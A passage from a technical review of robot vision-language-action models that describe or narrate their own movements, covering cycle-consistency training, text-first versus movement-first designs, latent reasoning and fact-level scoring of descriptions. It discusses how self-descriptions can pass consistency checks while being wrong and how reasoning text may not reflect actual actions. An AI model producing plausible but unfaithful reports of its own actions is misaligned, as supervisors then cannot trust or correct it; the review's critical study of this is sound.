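| A separate model for each task | 78% | 78% | 92% |
| One joint model | 83% | 80% | 92% |
| One joint model with self-training | 93% | 85% | 95% |

Joint training improved describing by two scenes out of 100. A score of 80% on 100 scenes has a margin of error of about eight points, so this is no real evidence that learning to act helps a model describe. Self-training improved describing by five more scenes, which is only slightly better evidence of a benefit. The gain in acting, from 83% to 93%, is more convincing. More demonstrations did not help describing either. The version trained on 4,000 demonstrations acted correctly in 95% of scenes but described only 76% correctly.

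It is also unclear how much the judge contributed, because the comparison has no version retrained on unfiltered self-made actions. The gain could come partly from having more examples. In a smaller experiment, Hong and colleagues started with 100 demonstrations and added 100 self-made examples in each of three rounds. At first this model did worse at acting and describing than one trained on the same number of real demonstrations. It improved with each round and overtook the other model at judging.

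In the first version of their abstract, Hong and colleagues reported that LACY improved task success by 56.46% on average over baseline methods. The revised abstract gives 50.56 percentage points. Both abstracts present the figure as task success, which readers will probably take to mean moving objects correctly, and neither gives a separate gain for descriptions. But the revised figure equals the gap between LACY's average over acting, describing and judging (88.67%) and the average of three baselines over the same tasks (38.11%).

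The baselines were also weak. They were LLaVA-NeXT before fine-tuning and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with and without the true object positions in its prompt. None had trained on the robot data. For describing alone, LACY scored 76%, GPT-4o about 40% and the original LLaVA-NeXT 6%. One entry in the average looks wrong. GPT-4o scored 76% at judging without the object positions but 8% with them. Guessing should score far higher than 8% on a yes-or-no question, and the accompanying text describes GPT-4o's results with positions as near-perfect.

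### The test on real images

The gap between acting and describing was largest when Hong and colleagues moved from simulation to photographs of a real table. They tested the model on 50 unseen scenes, before and after training it further on 212 real demonstrations.

| Version | Acting | Describing | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, simulation only | 78% | 36% | 94% |
| Separate models, with real data | 82% | 80% | 94% |
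| Joint model, simulation only | 80% | 28% | 98% |
| Joint model, with real data | 88% | 88% | 98% |

Without real data, the joint model chose a correct action in 40 of the 50 scenes but described only 14 correctly, so sharing one network did not make it equally good at both. The separate models did slightly better at describing, with 18 correct. Most of the failures were wrong object names. Acting probably suffered less because the instruction already contains the name, so the model only has to find the best match in the image. To describe an action, it has to produce the name itself.

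The judge scored 98% in the same test. It can correctly determine whether two sentences agree even when one or both are false of the scene, so a high judging score is no reason to trust the descriptions. A developer who moves such a model to a new camera or a new set of objects has to test its descriptions separately, because good performance at acting can hide a collapse in their accuracy.

These percentages measure only the choice of points. When a Franka Panda arm carried out the joint model's actions, it grasped the object in 72.5% of attempts and completed the whole move in 60%. Failures usually occurred because the pick point was on the right object but too close to its edge. LACY's description, like NICO's, would not show the failure, because the model writes it from the two points and an image taken before the move. For a supervisor, the description is closer to a statement of the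 plan than to an account of what happened.

### When both sentences agree and both are wrong

The loop relies on *cycle consistency*, the idea from image generation that if a model translates something into another form and back, the result should match the original. LACY turns an instruction into an action and the action back into a sentence. If the sentence doesn't match the instruction, something went wrong. A match is weaker evidence that both steps were right, because the model can make the same error in acting and describing, as when Plappert and colleagues' two networks both confused wiping with mixing.

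Suppose a mustard bottle and a bottle of yellow dish soap are on the table, and the model swaps their names in its object list. When told to put the mustard bottle in the top left, it picks up the soap. To describe this action, it lists the objects again, makes the same mistake, and writes that the mustard bottle goes to the top left. The description is identical to the instruction, so the judge correctly gives the pair a high score.

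The problem is general. Let $f^*$ be perfect acting and $g^*$ perfect describing, so that $g^*(f^*(l)) = l$ for any instruction $l$. Let $p$ swap two object names in a sentence. A model that confuses the two objects acts by $f(l) = f^*(p(l))$ and describes by $g(a) = p(g^*(a))$. Its round trip is

$$g(f(l)) = p\big(g^*(f^*(p(l)))\big) = p(p(l)) = l,$$

since swapping the names twice restores the original sentence. The faulty model passes the check as perfectly as a faultless one, and no threshold or number of votes can separate them.

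In LACY, a case like this usually gets a high score on the first pass. The software then treats it as mastered and generates no more data for it, so the loop skips an error it should correct. If the first score is low for some other reason, the sampled actions may move the soap, win the vote and enter the training data paired with a sentence about mustard. The original demonstration, in which the arm moved the correct bottle, stays in the data and limits the effect of the bad example.

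To see how errors can build up, suppose a simpler filter keeps every action whose round trip matches. Of 100 actions, 20 are wrong, and for 10 of those the model makes the same mistake when describing the action. If its descriptions are otherwise faultless, the filter keeps 80 correct actions and 10 wrong ones. This usefully cuts the error rate from 20% to 11%, but in the remaining errors the model's words and actions agree, and retraining reinforces them. Hong and colleagues do not report how many of the actions LACY kept were wrong, although a simulator could count them.

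The check also misses errors too small to change the sentence. An absolute sentence is the same for any spot within a cell a third of the workspace wide, and the model describes a pick point at the edge of a block in the same words as one at its centre. The loop therefore cannot correct the off-centre grasps that caused most of the failures on the real arm.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They did not train the judge to assess the object list, so a wrong list can pass into the new data and lead the model to pick in the wrong place. They plan a more robust module for perception and checking. A better judge of sentences would not be enough, though, because the judge's answer in the mustard case was correct.

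### What an independent check would add

An independent check needs evidence unaffected by the model's own error. For LACY, the easiest source is the training data, because each example in the loop includes the action from the original demonstration, which the algorithm never uses. Comparing the sampled pick point with the demonstrated one would catch the soap error. The place point needs a looser rule, because many spots count as the top right of a bottle, but the software could check it directly with the distance and grid rules behind the templates.

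A simulator can check more because it stores the true name and position of every object. It can run the move and test whether the named object ended up in the named place, which would also catch failed grasps.

On a real robot, the evidence has to come from sensors. A photograph taken after the move shows whether the block has moved, and the gripper's readings can show whether its fingers closed on something. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) gives a VLM the robot's joint and gripper-position data along with the images, and has it caption each part of a task before summarising the whole. The captions are meant to label data for imitation learning, but the same inputs could help a model that describes a robot's actions report what a single image from before the move cannot show.

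A second model can also monitor the robot as it works. In *CycleVLA* (2026), the policy tracks its progress and flags the transitions between subtasks, where failures are most frequent. At each transition, a VLM predicts whether the current attempt will fail. If it predicts failure, the robot backtracks and tries again. The VLM judges the scene rather than comparing two sentences, so the same wrong name appearing in both sentences would not determine its prediction.

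A second model can still make the same mistakes as the robot's model, even if it has different weights. Two VLMs trained on similar web images may both mistake dish soap for mustard. A developer can measure this overlap by counting how often the robot and the checker are both wrong on scenes where the correct answer is known. If each is wrong in 10% of scenes and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about 1%. If both were wrong in 6%, the checker would be missing more than half of the robot's mistakes.

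### Larger models that learn to describe

Other groups have built action descriptions into large models since 2024. Most did so to improve the robot's actions, and few measured whether the descriptions were true.

*Enabling action crossmodality for a pretrained large language model*, by Caesar, Özdemir and colleagues, introduces CrossT5, the Hamburg group's successor to PTAE. The group inserted PTAE's transformer between the encoder and decoder of T5, a language model that can translate and has 60 million parameters in its small version. They kept T5's weights fixed and trained only the transformer and the parts that read and produce joint values, using 1,080 simulated recordings of NICO moving cubes.

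The difficulty was teaching the new part to describe without ruining T5's translations from English to German. When the loss compared only the hidden codes in the middle of the network, the model scored 0% on describing. When it compared only the output words, translation fell to about 6%. Caesar and colleagues solved this by using the hidden codes for translation and the words for everything else. Measured by word overlap, CrossT5 then matched T5's own translations at 97% and described the cube movements at 99% to 100%. It also handled commands phrased more naturally than those in its training data. Even with the hardest of nine phrasings, it moved the right cube the right way in about 85% of cases. The language model widened the range of commands the robot can follow, but its descriptions are still only two words long, such as "push blue", because the captions limit what it reports.

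CrossT5 could not handle unfamiliar objects. Griebenow, Özdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Vocabulary Robotic Object Manipulation using Foundation Models*, added OWLv2, a separate pretrained object detector. On six new objects, including a mug and a ball, correct descriptions rose from 0% to 100% and failed actions fell from 100% to 17.6%. On the familiar cubes, however, failed actions rose from 1.4% to 15.3%. The perfect description score is weak evidence of the translator's own ability. The translator's only visual input is the target object's position, which cannot distinguish a mug from a ball, so the name presumably comes from the detector. If the detector gets a name wrong, the description will be wrong too.

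In driving, the same idea works as an extra training loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, turn a car's planned path into tokens that share a vocabulary with words. Their model, LinkVLA, learns to produce the path from the instruction and the instruction from the path, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{generation}} + \lambda L_{\text{understanding}},$$

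where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the describing task. Adding the second term raised success at following instructions from 81.87% to 87.16%. On 220 simulated routes, the share completed successfully rose from 72.27% to 74.55%, a difference of five routes. Scores for answering questions and commenting on the drive also improved. Wang and colleagues do not score the sentences that the model produces from paths, so the experiment supports describing as a way to train a better driver, and leaves open whether the descriptions are accurate.

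The same gap appears at a much larger scale in *Dynin-Robotics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model on about 1.33 million robot trajectories from 48 datasets. The model represents words, images and actions as tokens and learns by filling in hidden ones. Hiding the action trains it to act, and hiding the instruction trains it to recover the instruction from images of the trajectory. It averaged 98.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 78.4% on a real arm. The paper shows selected examples of the recovered instructions but gives no score for them. The model also recovers instructions from images rather than action tokens, so the task is closer to captioning a video than to translating actions into words. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) also trains on detailed captions of actions, mainly to keep the model's grasp of language and images from degrading as it learns to control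 robots.

Learning from descriptions can improve a robot's actions even if the finished robot never describes anything. Many VLAs compress short stretches of movement into a fixed set of codes, which developers usually train only to reproduce the movement. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, also required that a frozen language model be able to recover the instruction from the codes. In 96 simulated attempts per policy, success rose from 42.7% to 71.9%. They discarded the language model after training, so the policy cannot produce descriptions for a supervisor to read. This is the clearest case for treating better performance and readable reports as separate benefits.

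Li and colleagues also measured how much the movement contributes to the choice of verb. It added 0.059 bits of information about the verb to what images from before and after the action provided, compared with the 0.282 bits that the images added to the movement. A system that is given only the outcome will therefore miss some information about the verb, especially for verbs such as "move" and "put", whose results can look alike.

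Despite its name, *NarrativeFlow* (Kobayashi, Seno and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions only to train its policy, which never learns to produce them. An outside model writes captions of how the scene changes between the first image and the goal image, and an extra loss pulls one of the policy's internal codes towards the meaning of those captions. When the robot runs, NarrativeFlow takes an instruction and an image and outputs the motion of points in the image, with no text.

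Research on human motion is further ahead in testing models both on generating motion from text and on describing motion in text. *Möbius* (2026) generates, edits and describes body movements in one model with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In *Open-UniMo*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test round trips from text to motion to text, and from motion to text to motion. A model that consistently swapped two meanings would pass both tests. But their benchmark also uses an outside VLM to score separately whether the motion fits the text and whether the description gets the details right, and they checked its scores against human preferences. A robot model could be tested the same way, with round trips as a first filter that takes little compute and an outside judge to catch the errors they miss.

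## Training a robot to state its next step as it acts

LACY generates its descriptions in a separate run, after it has chosen an action. A person working beside a robot usually wants the description during the movement or shortly before it. A developer can train one model to produce text and movement in the same output, but then has to decide where in the output to put the text.

### Text before the movement, after it, or not at all

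A model that writes the text first works like the reasoning policies described earlier: it computes $\pi(z\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid z,o)$, with $o$ for the observation, $z$ for the text and $a$ for the movement. A model that outputs the movement first computes

$$\pi(a\mid o)\,\pi(z\mid a,o).$$

A developer can also have the model do its intermediate work in *internal states*, lists of numbers that no person can read directly.

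| Design | What a listener gains | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | A warning before the arm moves, in words that can affect the movement | Whether the movement follows the words, and whether it depended on them |
| Movement first | Words that can take the chosen movement into account, with no delay to the arm | Whether the words are true; they cannot have influenced that movement |
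| Internal states | A faster robot | What the robot will do, unless a decoder turns the states into words, and then whether the decoder is right |

If NICO ran a text-first model and wrote "slide red quickly" when told to slide the blue cube, a person could stop the arm in time. With a movement-first model, the same mistake would appear in the text only after the network had set the joint values.

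### Wulff and colleagues' test of both orders

Wulff and colleagues compared the two orders with PaliGemma, a VLM with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it on Language-Table, a set of recordings in which a robot arm pushes objects across a board with a pointer. Their version has 23,019 episodes with 399,846 captions, about 17 per episode. Each episode has a long-term goal, and each caption names the step the robot is carrying out during part of the episode. The model receives the goal and a camera image and should output the caption and the pointer's next displacement.

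Wulff and colleagues limited each of the displacement's two numbers to the range from −0.05 to 0.05, divided that range into equal bins and gave every bin its own token. With 50 bins, each is 0.002 wide, so a displacement of (0.013, −0.021) falls into bins 31 and 14, counting from zero. With 10 bins, the same displacement falls into bins 6 and 2. The software turns the tokens back into a movement by taking the middle value of each bin.

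After this step, training is ordinary language modelling. Its drawback for movements is that the loss treats every wrong token alike. If the correct bins are 20 and 25, the loss can be as high for an answer of 21 and 24 as for 5 and 45, although the first answer is nearly right.

The researchers scored the sentences with BLEU and with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words. They scored the movements by mean squared error and by cosine similarity,

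$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot\hat a}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\hat a\rVert},$$

where $a$ is the recorded displacement and $\hat a$ the generated one. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Directions that have nothing to do with each other average 0.

| Order | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | 0.509 | 0.151 | 0.011 | 0.0024 |
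| Movement first | 0.525 | 0.133 | 0.038 | 0.0024 |

Wulff and colleagues conclude that movements are more accurate when the model generates them before the text. But both cosine values are close to zero and the squared errors are equal, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either order. The difference in ROUGE is doubtful too. Two of their other tables list what looks like the same text-first model, with identical values for the other three measures, but give its ROUGE score as 0.526, which eliminates the advantage.

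### Do words and movements improve together?

Wulff and colleagues also report that generating the movement and the sentence together in many cases improves both. The main evidence is their tests of different bin sizes and of extra pretraining, in which the model answered 94,997 questions about the next step in robot videos from the RoboVQA dataset. The table gives the cosine similarity between the generated and recorded movements.

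| Setting | Movement only | Text and movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bins | 0.006 | 0.145 |
| 25 bins | −0.011 | 0.097 |
| 50 bins | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 50 bins, with pretraining | 0.011 | 0.160 |

Adding text clearly raised the score in three of these four settings. In the fourth, 50 bins without pretraining, it did not help, and the squared error was slightly worse (0.0024 against 0.0023). A further comparison, with the image-processing part of the network frozen, also showed no real gain.

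Even the best score, 0.16, is low. A model would get the same score if its every movement were off by 81 degrees. The squared errors, between 0.0020 and 0.0024, are not reassuring either. Wulff and colleagues chose the limit of 0.05 to cover at least one standard deviation of the recorded movements. If those movements average out near zero, a program that always kept the pointer still would have an error of at most about 0.0025 per direction. A movement can differ from the recorded one and still be sensible, since there is often more than one way to push an object to its goal. Measuring task success would show whether the model's movements work, but the researchers compared outputs with recordings and never ran the policy.

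The claim about sentences has less support, because their tables include no model that produces only text. Sentences scored somewhat higher in ROUGE with 10 bins than with 50 (0.547 against 0.526), but ROUGE measures word overlap, which is crude here. In one example, the model wrote "move" where the caption had "place", and gave the destination as the centre rather than a position diagonal to a green star. Without the image, nobody can tell whether these are the same spot.

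The results suggest that text can help a weak policy learn, but the robot's movements were too inaccurate to show whether its sentences match what it does. Wulff and colleagues concede that nothing in the training guarantees this match.

### How a policy learns to reason before it moves

Embodied chain-of-thought has the robot write much more than a one-sentence announcement like Wulff and colleagues', and always before it moves. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built on OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters. Their policy restates the task, then writes the plan, subtask, motion and positions, with reasons for the subtask and the motion. Finally, it outputs the movement as seven tokens. On a real arm, it succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same recordings without the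 text. From an unfamiliar camera position, the figures were 64% and 30%. A version that wrote only about subtasks reached 48% from both camera positions, so a large part of the gain came from making the model locate things in the image.

The text also helped Zawalski and colleagues find the cause of some failures. When the robot was told to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, its text had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. But they caution that the policy could write one plan and then deviate from it. They found that text and movement often correlate strongly, but gave no figure.

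Writing all of this before every movement is wasteful when the plan has not changed. In *OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses between reasoning and acting at each step by first outputting one of two special tokens. When it reasons, it writes a description of the scene, a plan, a summary of what it has done and the next step. When it acts, it computes a movement from the current images, the robot's proprioception and its most recent text.

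The model learns this choice from recordings labelled at the moments that call for new text, such as the end of a subtask or a failed grasp. The correct token is "reason" if the old text is still in the input at one of those moments, and "act" otherwise. On a long cooking task, the robot took about as long as one that wrote nothing.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, use the same kind of switching tokens and write out the training objective. With $g$ for the instruction and $z_j$ for the text of the $j$-th stretch, it is

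$$L = \lambda_{\text{reason}} L_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}} L_{\text{act}},$$

$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\log \pi(z_j \mid o_t, z_{j-1}, g), \qquad L_{\text{act}} = -\sum_{t'} \log \pi(a_{t'} \mid o_{t'}, z_j, g).$$

The two weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. $L_{\text{reason}}$ is small when the model assigns a high probability to the labelled text, given the current image and the previous text. $L_{\text{act}}$ is small when the model assigns a high probability to the recorded movements, given the images and the labelled text. In practice, an *action expert*, a separate part of the network, produces the movements by turning random noise into a smooth movement, and $L_{\text{act}}$ measures how well it does this.

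Wu and colleagues point out that neither term rewards the model for carrying out its own text. In training, $z_j$ is always the label, so the action expert never works from a sentence the model wrote. It also has little need for the label. When the label names the blue cube, the instruction and the recorded arm movement nearly always concern the blue cube too, so a network that ignored $z_j$ and used only $o$ and $g$ could reach a similar loss. Experiments that change the text can test whether a trained policy does this.

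### Where the labels come from

Most robot recordings come with a single instruction and no reasoning text. Writing that text by hand for millions of steps is impractical, so developers use other models to generate it.

Zawalski and colleagues used five models to annotate a collection of 60,000 demonstrations, with more than 2.5 million steps. The process took seven days. A VLM described each scene, an object detector found the objects it mentioned, and two more models located the gripper. Software worked out simple movements, such as "move left", from the arm's recorded positions over the next four steps. Finally, Google's Gemini received the instruction, the scene description and the list of movements, and wrote the plan, the subtasks and a short reason for each step.

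The parts of such a label therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The movement, such as "move left", comes from a measurement and nearly always matches the recording. The reason is a guess by a language model that had already been given the direction of the movement. It is a rationalization in Kim and colleagues' sense, and a policy trained to imitate it learns to produce plausible reasons for a movement, which may differ from those of the person who steered the arm.

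Lin and colleagues start with a human-written plan for the task. Gemini looks at 32 frames of each recording, marks where each subtask ends and describes the scene at those points. In the cooking task, people judged 81.5% of the marked intervals correct and 83.3% of the scene descriptions reasonable. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, about 68% of the labels would be right on both counts. The software fills in the summary of past steps by copying the earlier items of the plan, so the summary depends even less on what the recording shows. Unless the data includes failures, the model learns to report each earlier step as done because the plan has reached the next one. Lin and colleagues did collect and label recordings of recovery from failures. Wu and colleagues also had Gemini write the labels, then checked all of them by hand.

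In 2026, Hugging Face added this kind of labelling to LeRobot, its open-source robotics software. According to *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026), a VLM first describes what is visible in a recording, without guessing at the task. It then uses this description to divide the recording into subtasks. To keep costs down, the software combines frames taken every half second into grids, with the time printed on each frame. Labelling 100 recordings of 30 seconds each costs about $1.20 in computing.

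Hugging Face tested the pipeline on 100 recordings that people had divided into 743 subtasks. The pipeline scored 0.197 for finding the same segments, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and extra segments lower the score. When a segment matched, its label agreed with the human one 61% of the time. The score for getting both right was 0.121. The article describes this as roughly 1.8 times an open baseline of 0.110, but it is only 1.1 times that. It is the segment score, 0.197, that is about 1.8 times the baseline.

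The same article argues that VLMs are now good enough for the job, but that untrustworthy labels are worse than none because developers train on them. People disagree about where one subtask ends and the next begins, so the scores partly reflect different conventions. Even so, the scores are still too low to justify training a supervised robot on these labels without checking them.

A label error can affect both the text a robot writes and the way it moves. Suppose a recording at 30 frames per second shows an arm picking up a kettle and carrying it to a burner. If the label changes one second late, 30 frames pair the text "pick up the kettle" with movements towards the burner. $L_{\text{reason}}$ then trains the model to write an outdated subtask, and $L_{\text{act}}$ trains it to carry the kettle away while its input text still says to pick it up. Enough of these frames would train the action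 expert to rely less on the text. A wrong object name does similar harm. If the developer scores the finished model against labels from the same pipeline, the errors will count as correct answers.

LeRobot can also store short spoken replies such as "On it", and a policy can learn to produce them. The software does not yet pass them to a speech system, so the robot does not say them aloud.

### Commentary from cars, and steps from large laboratories

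Labels can also come from people who talk while driving. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*, the British company Wayve trained LINGO-1, launched in September 2023, on commentary that expert drivers gave as they drove. These labels are better evidence of a driver's reasons than those in Kim and colleagues' data, whose annotators only watched dashcam video, but the reasons are still the human driver's and not the model's. LINGO-1 was also an "open-loop" commentator, meaning that its output did not control the car.

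Its successor, LINGO-2, combines commentary and control in one model. Wood (2024), in *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*, reports that LINGO-2 is a closed-loop model, so its output drives the car, and that it was the first model combining vision, language and action to be tested on public roads. Wayve says the model uses language both to explain its driving and to help determine it. These are separate claims, and a demonstration of fluent commentary supports neither.

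Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Wayve and the University of Tübingen, object in *SimLingo* to the usual practice of testing a driving model's language by asking it questions about the scene. A model can answer these questions well and still drive in a way that contradicts its answers. *SimLingo* therefore makes aligning language with action a separate goal, alongside driving and answering questions.

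Other large developers have also built models that write text before acting. Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$ can predict a subtask before each movement, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model, writes a "chain of causation" that links what is on the road to what the car should do. Google DeepMind has fine-tuned a version of Gemini Robotics to reason before acting. Developers can also run $\pi_{0.5}$ without its subtask text, and they have a strong incentive to do so.

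### Skipping the text to save time

Zawalski and colleagues' policy generates about 350 tokens per step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA, which slows it down. One way to speed it up is to keep the plan and subtask fixed for five steps, which made the policy 24% faster. The success rate did not fall (72%, against 63% without the change, in only 25 trials), but a person reading the plan on a screen may see text from several steps earlier.

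Leaving out the text saves even more time. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, measured 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second with text and 3 to 4 without it on the same graphics card. The text might help by improving the network's internal representations, by making the step from image to movement easier to learn, or just by giving the network more tokens to compute with. To test these explanations, the team trained a variant for each and compared it with an ordinary VLA on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks.

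| Training | Text at run time | Change in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to write the text, then learn to move | None | +5.4 |
| Learn both at once, from separate examples | None | +1.9 |
| Read the text but never learn to write it | None | +2.9 |
| Add meaningless filler tokens | Filler only | −3.8 |

The most successful shortcut was *reasoning dropout*. The model trains on examples of text followed by movement, with the text left out of a random share of them, so it also learns to act without text. It reached 89.4% with no text at run time, compared with 90.8% for a policy that always writes the text. Chen and colleagues infer that most of the benefit comes from learning to produce meaningful text, since extra tokens alone lowered performance.

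On a real arm with more varied tasks, writing the text still helped. The full chain-of-thought policy did best, and the dropout policy did better with its text switched on than off. Without the text, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. A developer can switch the text on for an inspection and off for normal work, but the robot inspected would then behave differently from the one in use.

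Lu, You and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison in *TacitVLA*. They trained two policies on the same text and movements. The action expert can access the reasoning text in one policy, but a mask blocks it in the other, called TacitVLA, where the rest of the network still learns to generate the text. They trained a third policy without any reasoning text.

| Test | No reasoning text | Action expert reads the text | Text masked (TacitVLA) |
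|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tasks (RoboMME) | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| Long tasks that need memory (RMBench) | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Altered versions of LIBERO tasks | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

TacitVLA performed as well as the policy that reads its text, and on LIBERO it produced its movements in 147 milliseconds instead of 495. None of these tests used a physical robot, which may be why skipping the text worked better here than in Chen and colleagues' study. Lu and colleagues also trained their fast policy from the start to act without the current text, whereas switching text off in a policy that has learned to use it can worsen its performance.

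The equal success rates show that a policy can learn from reasoning text, write it fluently and act well even when the text cannot affect its movements. Better performance is therefore again no evidence that a robot acts on what it writes. The other policy may still use its text, since equal success rates do not rule that out.

Lu and colleagues suggest that TacitVLA could still write its text during the movement, to make safety-critical systems easier to interpret, but they leave this to future work. Such text would be more weakly linked to the movement than in either order in Wulff and colleagues' experiment, because neither the action expert nor the text generator receives the other's output. If a car could pass an obstacle on either side, and the action expert's random starting noise decided which, the text could not reflect that choice.

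The memory tasks are an exception. In these tasks, the policy adds each subtask it writes to a list, which the action expert reads at later steps. In one task the robot has to press a button a set number of times, and the list is the only record of the count. Both policies with a list succeeded in about 74% of attempts, compared with 7.7% for the policy without one. This suggests that developers can make text matter by including information that the action expert needs and cannot get from the camera. The hierarchical systems in which the lower policy never receives the original instruction work on the same principle.

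### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some developers keep the intermediate reasoning steps but train the model to stop writing them in words. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) starts training with written reasoning and gradually replaces it with internal states, so the finished policy writes no text.

Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, keep a way back to words. A teacher model writes long reasoning texts, and a smaller amount of computation in a student model replaces them: six internal vectors instead of about 250 tokens. The student ran seven times faster than an earlier text-writing model of the same size. A separate language model, the *verbalizer*, learns to turn the six vectors into sentences. For each case, the researchers take the teacher's best text $z^+$ and its worst $z^-$, as judged by the teacher's reward, and minimise

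$$L_{\text{verb}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(z^+\mid h)}{p_0(z^+)} - \log\frac{p(z^-\mid h)}{p_0(z^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $h$ stands for the six vectors, $p$ is the probability the verbalizer gives a text with these vectors as input, and $p_0$ is the probability without them. The constant $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls when the vectors raise the probability of the good text more than that of the bad one. This training also improved the student's performance, since without it the average score on three tests of understanding and planning fell from 52.8 to 48.5.

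The verbalizer is optional after training, and its sentences never reach the part of the network that moves the robot. That part reads the states of other tokens, which encode the planned path in the image. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions, and add that this does not affect the robot's actions. That is reassuring for someone who cares only about the task, but it is a problem for a supervisor, because the robot can complete the task perfectly while the description is wrong, and nothing in its behaviour would reveal the error. The loss rewards sentences that resemble the teacher's good reasoning, but does not compare them with the movement the student then makes.

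Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for control, since a sentence such as "pick up the kettle" covers many successive movements without specifying any of them precisely. Their policy reasons in vectors that it never decodes into text. On a version of LIBERO with altered objects, positions and instructions, its average success rate was 64%, compared with 58% for $\pi_{0.5}$. They want the reasoning to be "shareable" and "verifiable" between models, meaning that a slowly updated copy of the network has to predict the right movement from the same vectors, a check that a person standing next to the robot cannot carry out.

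## Measuring whether a description matches the movement

A person who has watched a robot move can check whether a sentence about the movement is true without access to the robot's network. This makes accuracy the easiest property of a report to test. To score thousands of sentences, however, the developer has to decide what counts as an error and whether another model can do the checking.

Hong and colleagues could count each of LACY's descriptions as right or wrong because each one named one object and one place. A longer description can be right on nine points and wrong on the tenth, so it needs a finer procedure:

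1. Record attempts that the describing model has not trained on, including some that went wrong in ordinary use. Keep the joint and gripper readings along with the video.
2. Have people watch each recording and list what happened as small separate facts, such as which arm moved, what it gripped and where the object ended up. Two people should do part of the set independently, to find out how far people agree.
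3. Have the model describe each recording without the robot's instruction, and then again with it.
4. Compare each description with the list, one fact at a time.
5. Compute separate scores for wrong, missing and invented facts, and report failed attempts on their own.
6. If a model does the comparing, have people repeat a sample of its decisions and measure the agreement.

Many studies skip the list of facts and compare the description with a reference sentence, using word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE.

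### Why word overlap fails

Suppose the reference sentence is "the gripper puts the blue cube in the bowl". The first description below names the wrong object, and the second is correct but worded differently.

| Description | Words in common | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the gripper puts the red cube in the bowl" | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | 0.60 | No |
| "the arm places the blue block inside the bowl" | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | 0 | Yes |

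BLEU combines the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. For the first description, that gives

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6}\right)^{1/4} = 0.60.$$

The second description shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so it scores zero, although some versions of BLEU would raise its score slightly. Three of its five matching words are "the". Adding more reference sentences would improve the second description's score, but the first would still score well.

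Measures of word overlap and measures of meaning can rank the same models in opposite orders. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored explanations of robot failures with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and with a language model's rating of how close the meanings were. On one set of simulated failures, a general model called Cosmos-Reasoning scored 0.36 for meaning and 0.21 for ROUGE-L. A model fine-tuned on failure data scored 0.18 for meaning and 0.38 for ROUGE-L.

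The fine-tuned model may have learned the phrasing of the labels better than their content. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method behind these simulated failures. Its software writes explanations from templates, such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle". Replacing "roll" with "yaw" changes only one of the nine words but names a different fault.

### Scoring fact by fact

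*FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares captions with facts instead of reference sentences. The researchers had people review descriptions of 500 videos from ten public robot datasets, then split the descriptions into 11,631 "atomic facts", about 23 per video. The facts cover ten topics, including the order of actions, the arm that acts, the point of contact, the path of the movement, and failures and retries.

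A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro, gives each fact one of four labels. A *match* means the caption states the fact correctly, and a *partial match* means it states the fact too vaguely or incompletely. A *contradiction* means the caption conflicts with the fact, and an *omission* means it leaves the fact out. The judge's instructions allow synonyms and similar colour names, so calling a cube a "block" should not count as an error. The judge also counts *hallucinations*, which are actions in the caption that do not correspond to any fact.

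With $M$, $P$, $C$ and $O$ for the numbers of matches, partial matches, contradictions and omissions, $H$ for hallucinated actions and $S$ for all action steps in the caption, the scores are

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{M + 0.5P}{M+P+C}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{M+0.5P}{M+P+C+O},$$

$$\text{anti-hallucination} = 1-\frac{H}{S}, \qquad \text{overall} = \text{the mean of the three}.$$

Here is an invented caption of a robot moving a cup: "The right arm grasps the blue cup by the rim. It lifts the cup. It carries the cup sideways. It sets the cup down on the tray. It pushes the tray away."

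| Fact in the recording | Label |
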